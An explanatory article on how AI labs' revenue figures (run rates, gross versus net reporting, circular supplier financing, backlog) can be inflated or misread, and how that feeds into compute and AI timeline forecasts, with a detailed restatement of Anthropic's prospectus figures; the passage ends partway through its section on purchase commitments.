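# Inflated AI Revenue Figures and Their Effect on Compute and Timeline Forecasts

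## What the figures are and how they reach a forecast

Frontier labs, the companies and divisions that train the most capable AI models, need very large numbers of specialised chips, which they pay for with sales revenue, investors' money and credit. Forecasters therefore often use financial figures to estimate how much computing power (compute) the world will have in a given year, or when AI will reach some level of ability. They look at the revenue of labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, large cloud companies' spending on data centers, and the order books of the firms that supply both. The research group Epoch AI collects such data because labs improve their technology by scaling up compute and labor, and because, according to its *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), their revenue tracks how far AI is already affecting the world.

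For years, most of the labs' revenue figures came from press leaks and company announcements. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, warned that leaked numbers rarely match what companies report once they go public. Anthropic disclosed its accounts in October 2026 ahead of a stock-market listing, so forecasters can now compare leaked and announced figures with actual accounts for at least one lab.

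### One company, four figures

Larkfield, an invented lab, sells access to a chatbot and to the model behind it. In January it delivers $100 million of service, and each month after that it delivers 10% more, reaching $285 million in December. Its recognized revenue for the year, which is the revenue it books for that period under accounting rules, is the sum of the twelve months, or $2.14 billion. Its run rate, or annualized revenue, is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. Multiplying December's revenue by twelve gives a run rate of $3.42 billion, 60% more than the recognized revenue.

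Both numbers are correct. The run rate would match Larkfield's revenue over the next twelve months only if growth stopped in December; if sales kept growing at 10% a month, the lab would book about $6.7 billion. The gap between the run rate and the past year's revenue comes entirely from growth, and at 2% a month it would shrink to 11%. Anthropic had a wider gap in 2025. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its run rate at $9 billion by the end of that year, but it booked $4.6 billion for the whole year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

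No rule fixes how a company calculates a run rate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that the measure lies outside GAAP, the US accounting rules, and that some companies annualize recent bookings (orders signed) instead of revenue. According to one unnamed source in a Reuters Breakingviews report, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of pay-per-use sales by 13 and adds monthly subscription income multiplied by 12. Any unusual sales in those four weeks are therefore also multiplied by 13, which matters a good deal when growth is uneven. Anthropic's month-on-month growth fell from 88% in February 2026 to 4% in September, according to one analyst's calculation reported in The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026).

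A company can receive cash before or after it recognizes the revenue. Suppose that in October a customer pays Larkfield $120 million up front for a year of service. By the end of December Larkfield has delivered three months of service and recognized $30 million in revenue. The other $90 million is backlog, which is sales under contract that the company has not yet delivered or booked as revenue, usually listed in filings as remaining performance obligations. Customers who pay by use without committing to future spending don't add to backlog, however much they spend, so a lab can grow very fast with almost no backlog.

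Capital spending, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. If Larkfield buys $500 million of servers in July and writes them off evenly over five years, its capex for the year is $500 million but only $50 million appears among that year's costs. Labs rent much of their computing power, however, and the capex for rented machines belongs to the company that buys them. Suppose Larkfield signs a five-year, $5 billion contract with a cloud company in December. Larkfield now has a commitment to pay, and the cloud company has $5 billion of backlog and will record capex when it buys the machines. Neither has yet booked any revenue from the deal. How firm such a contract is depends on its terms. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, found that Anthropic could leave one of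 its compute leases on 90 days' notice from 2027, but must pay for others whether or not it uses the capacity.

### From customer payments to a forecast date

Seven links connect Larkfield's customers to a forecast of AI capability. Customer payments become lab revenue, revenue helps attract funding, and funding buys data centers and chips. Those add to the compute stock, which is all the working AI chips a company or the world has, weighted by performance. Part of the stock supplies training compute, the number of calculations used to train one model. Training compute raises the model's capability, and the forecaster turns expected capability into a date. Factors other than money matter at every link, so an error in revenue rarely reaches the forecast at full size.

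A lab's reported revenue depends partly on how it accounts for customers' payments. Many customers buy a lab's models through a cloud company, which bills them, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. The lab may count the full price as revenue or only the amount it receives.

Revenue is often a small part of a lab's funding. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by TheZvi, cites the company's prospectus as showing $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total capital and still held about $132 billion. Revenue on that scale probably matters less as cash than as evidence that helps a lab persuade investors and lenders. Interest rates, market mood and suppliers' willingness to extend credit also affect how much a lab can raise. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest labs plan deployments well beyond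 what their current profits can fund, and possibly beyond what they can raise alone, but concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

The amount of compute that funding buys depends on prices and physical supply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. It also finds that memory has grown to 63% of the cost of AI chip components, so a rise in memory prices can reduce how much compute a given budget buys. Compute supply also needs power and networking, and usable compute grows only as fast as the weakest of these, according to an explainer from Stanford. Labs often have to buy capacity before they know what their customers will want, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, so this year's orders reflect a guess about next year's revenue.

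The compute stock grows with new chips and their performance, and shrinks as old ones fail or go out of use. Epoch AI estimates chip numbers partly from companies' financial reports, so financial figures affect estimates of the stock too. A forecaster then has to estimate how much of the stock goes into training a single frontier model, because doubling the world's chips need not double the largest training run. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, and a lab also divides its share between serving customers, experiments and final training runs.

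Algorithms and data also affect how much capability a lab gets from its training compute. One sign of how fast they are improving is the price of a fixed level of AI performance, which has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Cheaper hardware and price competition also contribute to that decline, so it is an upper bound on the effect of better algorithms. The forecast date also depends on which milestone the forecaster has chosen and how much they expect AI to help with AI research.

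You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings more revenue, more revenue brings more compute, and more compute brings better AI. A forecaster who models that loop uses the revenue figure on every pass, so an error in it can compound.

### Four meanings of "inflated"

People who call AI revenue inflated may have any of four things in mind, and the remedy differs for each.

A company can misstate its accounts. If Larkfield booked the October customer's whole $120 million this year, it would overstate its revenue by $90 million and break the accounting rules.

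Companies can legally define revenue in ways that flatter them. Larkfield can quote its run rate where a reader expects a year's revenue. If its role in the sale supports the choice, it can also use gross reporting, which books the full price the customer pays, instead of net reporting, which leaves out the reseller's share. In Albergotti's example, when a customer buys $1 of model use through a cloud partner, OpenAI counts its 20 cents and Anthropic counts the whole dollar. Both follow US accounting rules, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, because Anthropic regards itself as the primary provider in such sales, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the primary provider in sales through Microsoft's cloud.

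Then there are sales that the supplier's own money pays for. A chipmaker invests in a customer, or lends to it, and the customer spends the money on chips. The sale is real and the chips arrive, so the chipmaker may book the revenue, but the sale is weaker evidence of demand than one to a customer with its own cash. (If nothing of substance changed hands, the companies would be misstating their accounts.)

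In the last meaning, each company may report accurately, but a total of their figures can be far too high because it counts the same spending more than once. Larkfield reports its $5 billion contract as a commitment, and the cloud company reports the same $5 billion as backlog. To fulfil the contract, the cloud company orders $3 billion of chips, which the chipmaker adds to its own backlog. The three figures add up to $13 billion, although they all come from one lab's decision to buy $5 billion of compute. The same mistake is possible with real figures. The Irish Times cites an estimate by the ratings agency Moody's that the five largest hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies) have $2.8 trillion of commitments off their balance sheets. That sum includes data centers whose capacity they will sell to Anthropic, which also reports its own commitments to buy.

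### A simple circular loop

Circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products, became a common complaint about the AI industry in 2025. Wildeford's *AI is probably not a bubble* describes one case, in which the chipmaker Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays the cloud company Oracle for compute, and Oracle buys Nvidia chips to provide it.

In an invented version with round numbers, a chipmaker invests $1 billion in Larkfield in return for shares. Larkfield spends the $1 billion on computing time from a cloud company, which spends $700 million of that on the chipmaker's chips. If we leave out the cost of making the chips and running the data center, the three companies end up as follows.

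| Company | Added revenue | Change in cash | What it has gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | $0.7 billion | −$0.3 billion | $1 billion of Larkfield shares |
| Cloud company | $1.0 billion | +$0.3 billion | $0.7 billion of chips |
| Larkfield | none | none | $1 billion of computing time |

The two suppliers have booked a total of $1.7 billion in revenue. Larkfield has booked none, because its customers haven't bought anything. Its income from customers will rise only later, if it uses the computing time to serve more people or to build a model they will pay more for. Evidence of circular deals is therefore a reason to discount chip and cloud revenue first, and does not by itself show that a lab's sales are overstated. This distinction is less clear when a supplier is also the lab's customer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic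 calls the large cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" in its prospectus. Whatever an investor spends on Claude for its own use counts toward Anthropic's revenue.

Commentators disagree about whether such loops are dangerous. Wildeford compares them to a carmaker lending a buyer the price of a car, which works as long as the buyer repays. He adds that the complaint applied mainly to OpenAI, since Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon could pay for their data centers out of existing cash flow. Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, counters that the demand for chips comes from the same circle of companies that are betting on AI. He likens the deals to those of the late 1990s, when vendors and their clients propped up each other's share prices. Wildeford's point about cash flow has weakened since he made it. In June 2026 Epoch AI found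 that the combined capex of those four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months. That makes more of the buildout dependent on outside money, though money from bond investors is not circular in the sense used here. The dispute matters less for counting chips than it does for shareholders, because a chip adds to the compute stock no matter who paid for it.

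### Three uses of a money figure

Forecasters can project revenue by extending its past trend. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) fits an exponential curve to OpenAI's annualized revenue and tests whether the growth rate has changed. The *Compute Forecast* behind the AI 2027 scenario likewise has the scenario's leading company growing both revenue and costs about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses investment in a similar way, to project how many models will pass a given amount of training compute. Even with perfect data, extending recent trends can overshoot, because growth this fast often slows as companies get larger. Epoch AI itself calls it an aggressive way to forecast revenue.

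How much an inflated figure distorts an extrapolated trend depends on whether the overstatement changes over time. If the figure is overstated by the same factor in every period, which is a level error, the growth rate doesn't change and the forecast reaches every future threshold too early by the same amount of time. For a forecaster who compares Larkfield's run rate with a threshold meant for a year's recognized revenue, that is about five months. If the overstatement changes over time, which is a growth error, the result is worse because the error widens with every year of the forecast. Larkfield's sales roughly triple each year, but a forecaster who compares last year's recognized revenue with this year's run rate, an easy mistake with figures gathered from the press, will calculate fivefold growth and extrapolate from that.

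Forecasters can also use revenue to check whether a lab could afford a given expense. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* expects the chip clusters used for frontier training to cost over $100 billion by 2030 on current trends, and argues that labs' revenue would justify investments of that size if it kept growing at its current rate. In a check like this, overstated revenue changes the result only if it lifts the figure above the amount required. Suppose Larkfield can spend at most 40% of a year's revenue on one training run, and the run costs $1 billion. The limit is $1.37 billion based on its run rate, which is enough, but only $0.86 billion based on its recognized revenue. The run rate may be the better guide for a training run next year, provided sales hold up. A lab with enough money from investors could pay in either case, so falling short on revenue alone doesn't show that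 it can't afford the run.

Finally, forecasters can use revenue as a proxy for capability, on the reasoning that people pay for what is useful. You and Bye say that revenue "puts a real-world handle on the usefulness of today's AI", and they point to a model by the AI Futures Project that relates revenue to the automation of coding and AI research. An inflated figure makes today's systems look more useful than they are, so the forecast starts from too advanced a point. Accurate revenue can also mislead. It can rise for a while with no improvement in the models, as more firms adopt what already exists, and falling prices can hide a real improvement, because customers get more work done for the same money. Suppliers' revenue is a poor proxy in any case. The $1.7 billion in the loop above, for example, does not measure what Larkfield's model can do.

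## Restating a headline revenue figure

Shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its newest headline figure was a run rate of $81 billion, which Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports from the company's filing. A forecaster can check six things about a figure like this: which period it covers, how the company calculated the run rate, whether it includes the resellers' share, whether an auditor has examined it, how much of it comes from a few customers, and whether those customers also invest in the company or supply it. The period usually matters most, because a fast-growing company's revenue can differ by a factor of two depending on the period used.

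### Period covered

Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion after booking $4.59 billion for the year. Fast growth can explain a gap of that size without any misstatement. If revenue grows at a steady rate and multiplies by G over a year, the run rate on the last day equals the year's revenue times ln G ÷ (1 − 1/G). That multiplier is 1.4 if revenue doubles over the year, 1.6 if it triples, and 2.0 if it grows fivefold.

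Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in 2025, from $1 billion, according to You and Bye. Had it grown at a steady rate, the ratio of year-end run rate to annual revenue would have been 2.5, or about 2.3 if the run rate is averaged over the last four weeks of the year. The actual ratio was just under 2.0, because growth was fastest early in the year. Revenue was $376 million in the first quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, and more than doubled to $787 million in the second, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives $2.545 billion for the first nine months, which leaves about $2.05 billion of the year's revenue for the fourth quarter, up 48% on the third.

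The same check identifies growth figures reported without the correct time period. InterCapital reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNBC that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Recognized revenue in that quarter was 2.3 times the previous quarter's. The 80-fold figure makes sense only as an annual rate, since a run rate that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year.

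### How the company calculates the run rate

Before the filing, an analyst complained to Morningstar that Anthropic's numbers were "all over the place" and that outsiders didn't know how the company tracked them. The prospectus now gives the definition, and according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, it is the 28-day formula that an unnamed source had described to Reuters Breakingviews.

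The formula's multiplier of 13 is sound because 13 periods of 28 days make 364 days, but the short window is a weakness. The Irish Times reported that usage fees made up 83% of revenue in the first half of 2026, so most of the run rate depends on four weeks of activity.

Mismatched dates can also mislead. The National Law Review points out that the prospectus would show a run rate for October 31 beside accounts that end on September 30. The $81 billion run rate is 19% more than four times third-quarter revenue, but much of that difference arose in October, after the quarter closed. The September 30 run rate is the one to compare with the accounts, and it was $71 billion according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

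### Anthropic's run rates against its accounts

Anthropic published its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes revenue of $16.956 billion for that quarter and $11.555 billion for the second quarter. First-half revenue was $16.286 billion, so first-quarter revenue was $4.731 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, give a starting point of $197 million a quarter at the end of 2024, seven quarters before the latest.

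The run rates come from the company's announcements and from press reports. Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025), which carries a Reuters story, gives the two run rates from autumn 2025. Augment gives $14 billion for the February 2026 funding round, InterCapital gives $30 billion for the start of the second quarter, and Fortune (2026) gives $47 billion for May. The $65 billion figure for the end of July, which You and Bye cite, comes from a press report.

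| Quarter | Recognized revenue | Four times that | Run rates from the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $0.20 billion | $0.8 billion | $1 billion at year-end |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $5.5 billion | over $5 billion in August, near $7 billion in October |
| Q4 2025 | $2.05 billion | $8.2 billion | $9 billion at year-end |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion in February, $30 billion in early April |
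| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | $47 billion in late May |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | $65 billion at end-July, $71 billion on September 30 |

The last two columns describe revenue at different moments. Four times a quarter's revenue is the average annual pace for the quarter, so it roughly matches the pace at mid-quarter, about six weeks before the quarter ends. A run rate based on 28 days matches the pace at the middle of those days, two weeks before its date. A run rate from the last day of a quarter should therefore exceed the quarterly figure by about one month's growth. In the fourth quarter of 2025, revenue was growing about 14% a month. Four times that quarter's revenue, plus 14%, is $9.3 billion, slightly more than the $9 billion the company reported.

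The run rate and the accounts are easiest to compare for the second quarter of 2026, because the 28 days before a date in late May centre on mid-May, the middle of the quarter. The run rate was $47 billion, and the accounts imply $46.2 billion. In the third quarter, the July and September run rates centre on dates about a month before and after mid-August. The midpoint of those two run rates is $68 billion, and the accounts imply $67.8 billion.

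Revenue grew so fast in the first quarter of 2026 that the exact dates of the figures matter. The estimate here assumes that the $14 billion figure dates from mid-February and the $30 billion figure from the first week of April. It places each in the middle of its 28 days and assumes smooth growth in between. This gives about $1.05 billion for January, $1.4 billion for February and $2.3 billion for March. The total is $4.75 billion, compared with $4.73 billion in the accounts. The close match is partly luck, since moving the April figure by a week changes the total by about $0.2 billion.

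The quarterly figures support the run rates, at least to the precision that rounded figures and approximate dates allow. An overstatement of 20% would be obvious in this table, but one of 5% could escape notice. The comparison is also a weak check on any single month. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, split the quarters into implied months and concluded that Anthropic barely grew from July to September. The run rates also show a slowdown, rising only 9% between the end of July and the end of September, but they rose 14% in October alone, after he had published.

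No financial accounts yet cover the $81 billion. If sales hold at October's pace through December, Anthropic will record about $20 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter. A result well below that would mean customers cut back or October was unusually strong. Either way, the $81 billion would have been a poor guide to the year ahead.

### The case against annualized revenue

In Mind Matters' *AI Startups are Measuring their Revenues in Likely Fraudulent Ways*, Jeffrey Funk argues that startups annualize revenue by multiplying one month's figure by twelve, even though promotions make their revenue swing wildly from month to month. He writes that a startup might also count a free three-month pilot as revenue, although the user will probably leave before the payments start, or count revenue from a customer who has agreed to pay only once the company has built a promised feature.

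Anthropic's accounts are good evidence against the charge in its own case. If free pilots or promised features had made up a large part of its run rates, recognized revenue would have fallen short of them quarter after quarter, and it didn't. But Funk mainly criticizes startups, and most of them haven't published enough to be tested the same way. Anthropic's result is weak evidence about a small company that chooses how to define its revenue and isn't preparing to go public.

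His argument about volatility is stronger. Annualized revenue is often called "annual recurring revenue", which suggests subscriptions that renew. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use and don't have to use as much next month. Anthropic's own term, "run-rate revenue", is more accurate. The run rates have been a fair record of what customers were spending at the time, but they don't show that the spending will continue.

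Comparing recognized revenue with the run rate can't settle Funk's remaining complaint. Citing the Wall Street Journal, he describes joint ventures in which OpenAI, Anthropic and others may in effect be paying partners to use their software. These sales would appear in both figures, so the figures would still agree. They should be examined as part of the check on who funds the customers.

### Gross and net reporting

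Gross reporting affects a growing share of Anthropic's revenue. According to Financial Express, sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 11% of the company's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026.

Marketplace sales made up 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or $2.16 billion. Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees on those sales, or 16%. Deducting the fees cuts its revenue for the year by about 8%, to $4.24 billion. In general, the percentage cut equals the marketplace share of revenue multiplied by the fraction of each marketplace dollar that the lab would no longer book. Here that is 0.47 × 0.16.

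The cut may be twice as large for 2026. Hindustan Times reports that fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half, compared with a year earlier. Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs totaled $120 million in that earlier period, so partner fees in the first half of 2026 must have been between $2.7 billion and $2.8 billion. That is about 17% of revenue. If the three cloud companies received all of it, they took about 35 cents of every dollar of marketplace sales. But the partners include other firms, so either the cloud companies' fees have roughly doubled as a share of sales or much of the money went to other partners. A forecaster can use 8% of revenue as the low case, which applies 2025's fee rate to 2026's marketplace sales, and 17% as the high case.

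In Albergotti's example, OpenAI counts 20 cents on the dollar. Counting Anthropic's marketplace revenue the same way would cut it by 80%, a much larger reduction.

| | Full price | After fees | Booking 20 cents per marketplace dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $4.24 billion | $2.9 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $13.5–15.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

The cut in the last column, about 38%, is so much larger because the contracts differ as well as the accounting. OpenAI's partner keeps 80 cents of each dollar, presumably because it also bears much of the cost of running the models, while Anthropic's partners kept 16 cents in 2025. Reporting Anthropic's own contracts strictly net would therefore give a figure near the middle column. The last column describes a hypothetical company with Anthropic's customers and OpenAI's contract, and is useful only for showing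 how much a comparison of the two labs depends on the convention.

The labs' combined run rate depends heavily on how marketplace sales are counted. One estimate puts it at $105 billion in August 2026, with $65 billion for Anthropic and just over $40 billion for OpenAI (You and Bye). If 48% of Anthropic's figure came through marketplaces, its run rate on OpenAI's net basis would be $40 billion, about the same as OpenAI's, and the combined total would fall to about $80 billion. Restating OpenAI's figure on a gross basis would be ideal, but that requires knowing how much use of its models Microsoft sells, which a run rate doesn't show.

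If a forecast treats revenue as a sign of how useful the models are, the gross figure is better, because it includes everything customers paid. The net figure is better for estimating what a lab can afford, because the lab can't spend money that a reseller keeps. Operating profit is the same on both bases, because net reporting removes the reseller's fee from both revenue and costs.

Because marketplace sales make up a growing share of revenue, gross reporting also slightly overstates Anthropic's growth. At a constant fee of 16 cents, the deduction rises from about 2% of revenue in 2023 to 8% in 2025. Over those two years, revenue grew 112-fold on the gross basis and about 105-fold on the net basis. If fees did double in 2026, the effect on that year's growth would be larger.

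### Audited, filed and leaked figures

A prospectus is stronger evidence than a press report, but some of its figures are more reliable than others. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts, including the $4.59 billion figure for 2025. The accounts for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited, as Rijo notes, and the run rate is management's own calculation even when it appears in a filing. According to the cover of Anthropic's amendment, the information may change and no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. However, executives and underwriters face legal liability for what a prospectus contains, which gives them a real incentive to get the numbers right.

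Anthropic's case also shows that leaks can be fairly accurate. Blodget used a reported revenue figure of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the filed figure was 1.5% lower. A leaked projection of $10.9 billion for the second quarter, reported by Augment, was 6% below what the company booked. The $16.8 billion that Anthropic gave investors for the third quarter, which TheZvi also cites, was 1% too low. These leaks came from material for investors who would soon be able to check it against a prospectus. Albergotti's general warning about leaked numbers may apply more to figures that nobody expects to verify.

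In October 2025, people familiar with Anthropic's plans told Reuters that the company was aiming for a run rate of $20 billion by the end of 2026, with $26 billion as its best case, according to Newsmax. It had passed the best case by April 2026. A forecaster who had discounted the target as hype would have been further from the truth, so forecasters should widen the range on both sides of a leaked figure rather than just lower it.

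OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, and Hindustan Times reports that the company has postponed its own listing until next year. The available figures come from company statements and reports from unnamed people. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its run rate had reached $10 billion, up from about $5.5 billion in December 2024. You and Bye put the run rate at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. Augment relays a report that OpenAI recognized roughly $5.7 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, but cautions that such figures are unaudited and may not be comparable with Anthropic's.

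Four times the quarterly figure of $5.7 billion is $22.8 billion. Subtracting Anthropic's share from You and Bye's combined totals implies that OpenAI's run rate was about $21 billion at the start of 2026 and $25 billion at the end of March, and $22.8 billion lies between the two. This is some reassurance, but it is a weaker test than the one of Anthropic's figures, because both sets of figures are unaudited and may come from the same people. You and Bye also say that the dates and amounts in such reports are too uncertain for calculations over short periods to be taken literally.

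An allowance of about 10% either way seems reasonable for OpenAI's run rate. Revenue that triples in a year grows almost 10% a month, so misdating a figure by one month creates an error of about that size. The allowance doesn't cover the difference between gross and net reporting, which needs a separate and possibly larger correction.

### Customer concentration

Even an accurate revenue figure can depend on a few customers. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than 10%, according to Financial Express. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. Muppidi and Hirsch report that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

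Some of Anthropic's largest customers are already trying to cut their spending. Hindustan Times reports that Meta and Microsoft have spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology but have recently pushed their staff toward tools developed in-house. If the top five customers still make up a quarter of revenue, halving their spending would lower the $81 billion run rate by an eighth, or about $10 billion, which is as much as it gained in October.

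The 10% ceiling also depends on gross reporting. Three cloud companies carried 48% of sales in the first half of 2026, so at least one of them accounted for 16% or more. Every customer can be below 10% only if Anthropic counts the businesses that buy through the clouds as its customers, rather than the clouds themselves. That is consistent with how it books the sales, and it is the right choice for judging demand, because those businesses decide whether to buy. But if one cloud company began to favour its own models, a large part of revenue could be at risk at once, and counting customers this way doesn't show that risk.

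Beyond the top five, the customer base is broad. Rijo reports more than 1,900 customers with at least $1 million of revenue over the past year and about 250 with at least $10 million. Net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier, was about 900%. Total revenue in the third quarter was 12 times that of a year earlier. If the retention figure covers all customers and a similar period, about three-quarters of current revenue comes from customers who were already buying a year ago. That growth could slow abruptly once those customers have rolled Claude out to everyone who wants it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* treats that as an open question and suggests that demand for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, may be nearing saturation.

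Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. The article says these customers probably include rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers. That revenue would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion for the first nine months. It is real and belongs in the accounts, but a forecaster might leave it out of a long-run projection because better enforcement by Anthropic would reduce it.

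Customer concentration is a reason to widen the range of forecast revenue, but not to reduce past revenue. A sensible low case for next year subtracts half of the top five customers' spending and all sales that break the terms. Together, these amounts are about 18% to 20% of total revenue, assuming the two groups don't overlap.

### Customers who are also investors or suppliers

Anthropic has many investors who also do business with it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times, and both sell it computing power. NDTV Profit lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Micron and the chipmaker TSMC among Anthropic's other investors, and reports that AMD, Broadcom, Google and others were to invest another $26 billion around the listing.

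Only purchases of Claude count as revenue, and Anthropic still held most of the investors' money at the end of June, so these sums don't measure how much revenue the suppliers fund. The 48% marketplace share doesn't measure this either, because customers who buy through a cloud company pay with their own money.

Anthropic hasn't named its largest customers or said how much its investors spend on Claude, so the supplier-funded part of its revenue can only be estimated as a range. The low estimate is zero, because Microsoft and Google can pay for software out of their ordinary business and would need it even if they held no shares in the company that makes it. Microsoft's efforts to move staff onto in-house tools support this reading, since a company that bought Claude mainly to prop up its investment would have little reason to discourage its use.

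The high case treats all spending by the top five customers as supplier-funded, which comes to 25% of revenue, or $8.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. This is almost certainly too high, because Khaleej Times names Meta as one of the largest customers, and Meta isn't among the investors listed by NDTV Profit or Hindustan Times. The high case leaves out investors who buy smaller amounts, and any discounts or credits that cloud companies give their own customers to spend on Claude, but those would have to be very large to offset the overcount.

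If Microsoft is the only investor among the very largest buyers, we can narrow the estimate. No customer accounts for more than 10% of revenue, so Microsoft's purchases for its own use came to at most $3.3 billion. I don't expect the true supplier-funded share to be far above 10%, but I can't rule that out from the published figures.

The same method works for OpenAI's joint ventures. According to Mind Matters, OpenAI is giving private equity firms about $1.5 billion to distribute its software, while those firms give the companies they own about $4 billion to buy it. The low case is again zero. In the high case, the whole $1.5 billion returns to OpenAI as sales within a year, which would be under 4% of a $40 billion run rate. The arrangement may deserve the suspicion it has attracted, but it is too small to explain much of OpenAI's growth.

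### Putting the corrections together

Each correction multiplies the figure, so the order of the corrections doesn't affect the result. The following mild and severe restatements of the past year's revenue start from Anthropic's run rate on September 30.

| Step | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate on September 30, 2026 | $71 billion | $71 billion |
| Recognized revenue, previous twelve months | $35.3 billion | $35.3 billion |
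| After partner fees (8% or 17%) | $32.5 billion | $29.3 billion |
| After supplier-funded sales (0% or 25%) | $32.5 billion | $22.0 billion |

The largest step in the table, from $71 billion to $35.3 billion, replaces September's annualized revenue with the total for a year in which revenue was far lower for much of the time. It removes no doubtful sales. A forecaster who wants the current pace should skip this step and start from four times third-quarter revenue, or $67.8 billion. The mild corrections then reduce that figure to $62 billion, and the severe ones reduce it to $42 billion.

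Either starting point is legitimate if the figure it is compared with covers the same period. Last year's compute spending should be compared with last year's revenue, and a contract that begins next month with the current pace of revenue. The more common mistake is to apply every correction in the table because each sounds prudent. Someone who compares $22 billion with next year's compute bill has removed growth that has already happened, and will conclude that Anthropic can afford far less compute than its customers are already paying for.

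## Restating backlog and capital spending

A cloud company's backlog and a lab's purchase commitments record the same contracts, one as seller and the other as buyer, and both can be much larger than revenue. By November 10, 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

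Restating a backlog figure takes five steps. The first is to identify the buyer, because a backlog is only as reliable as the company that owes the money. The second is to separate what the buyer must pay from what it can cancel or will owe only under certain conditions. The third is to spread the required payments over the years in which they fall due. The fourth is to remove any contract that another figure in the forecast already includes. The fifth is to assess whether the buyer can pay.

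### Why Anthropic's totals differ

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. The press published much larger totals in autumn 2026, partly because Anthropic had signed more contracts and partly because journalists counted different things. Anthropic left its own total blank in the public filing of October 26, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

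The first large total was $518 billion, from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be* gives amounts for six partners that add up to $518.2 billion: Broadcom ($161.2 billion), Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), xAI (up to $84.5 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and AMD (about $20 billion).

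The Wall Street Journal also saw a draft and reported over $600 billion. Its list, relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), includes $86 billion for Nvidia chips that Anthropic will rent from smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda. Adding that to Reuters' total gives $604 billion, so the two totals probably differ only by this item.

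By late October, the contracts with xAI (by then part of SpaceX), Microsoft and Google had grown by a combined $53 billion, bringing the total to $657 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch report a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which also includes up to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for more of Google's AI chips between 2028 and 2031.

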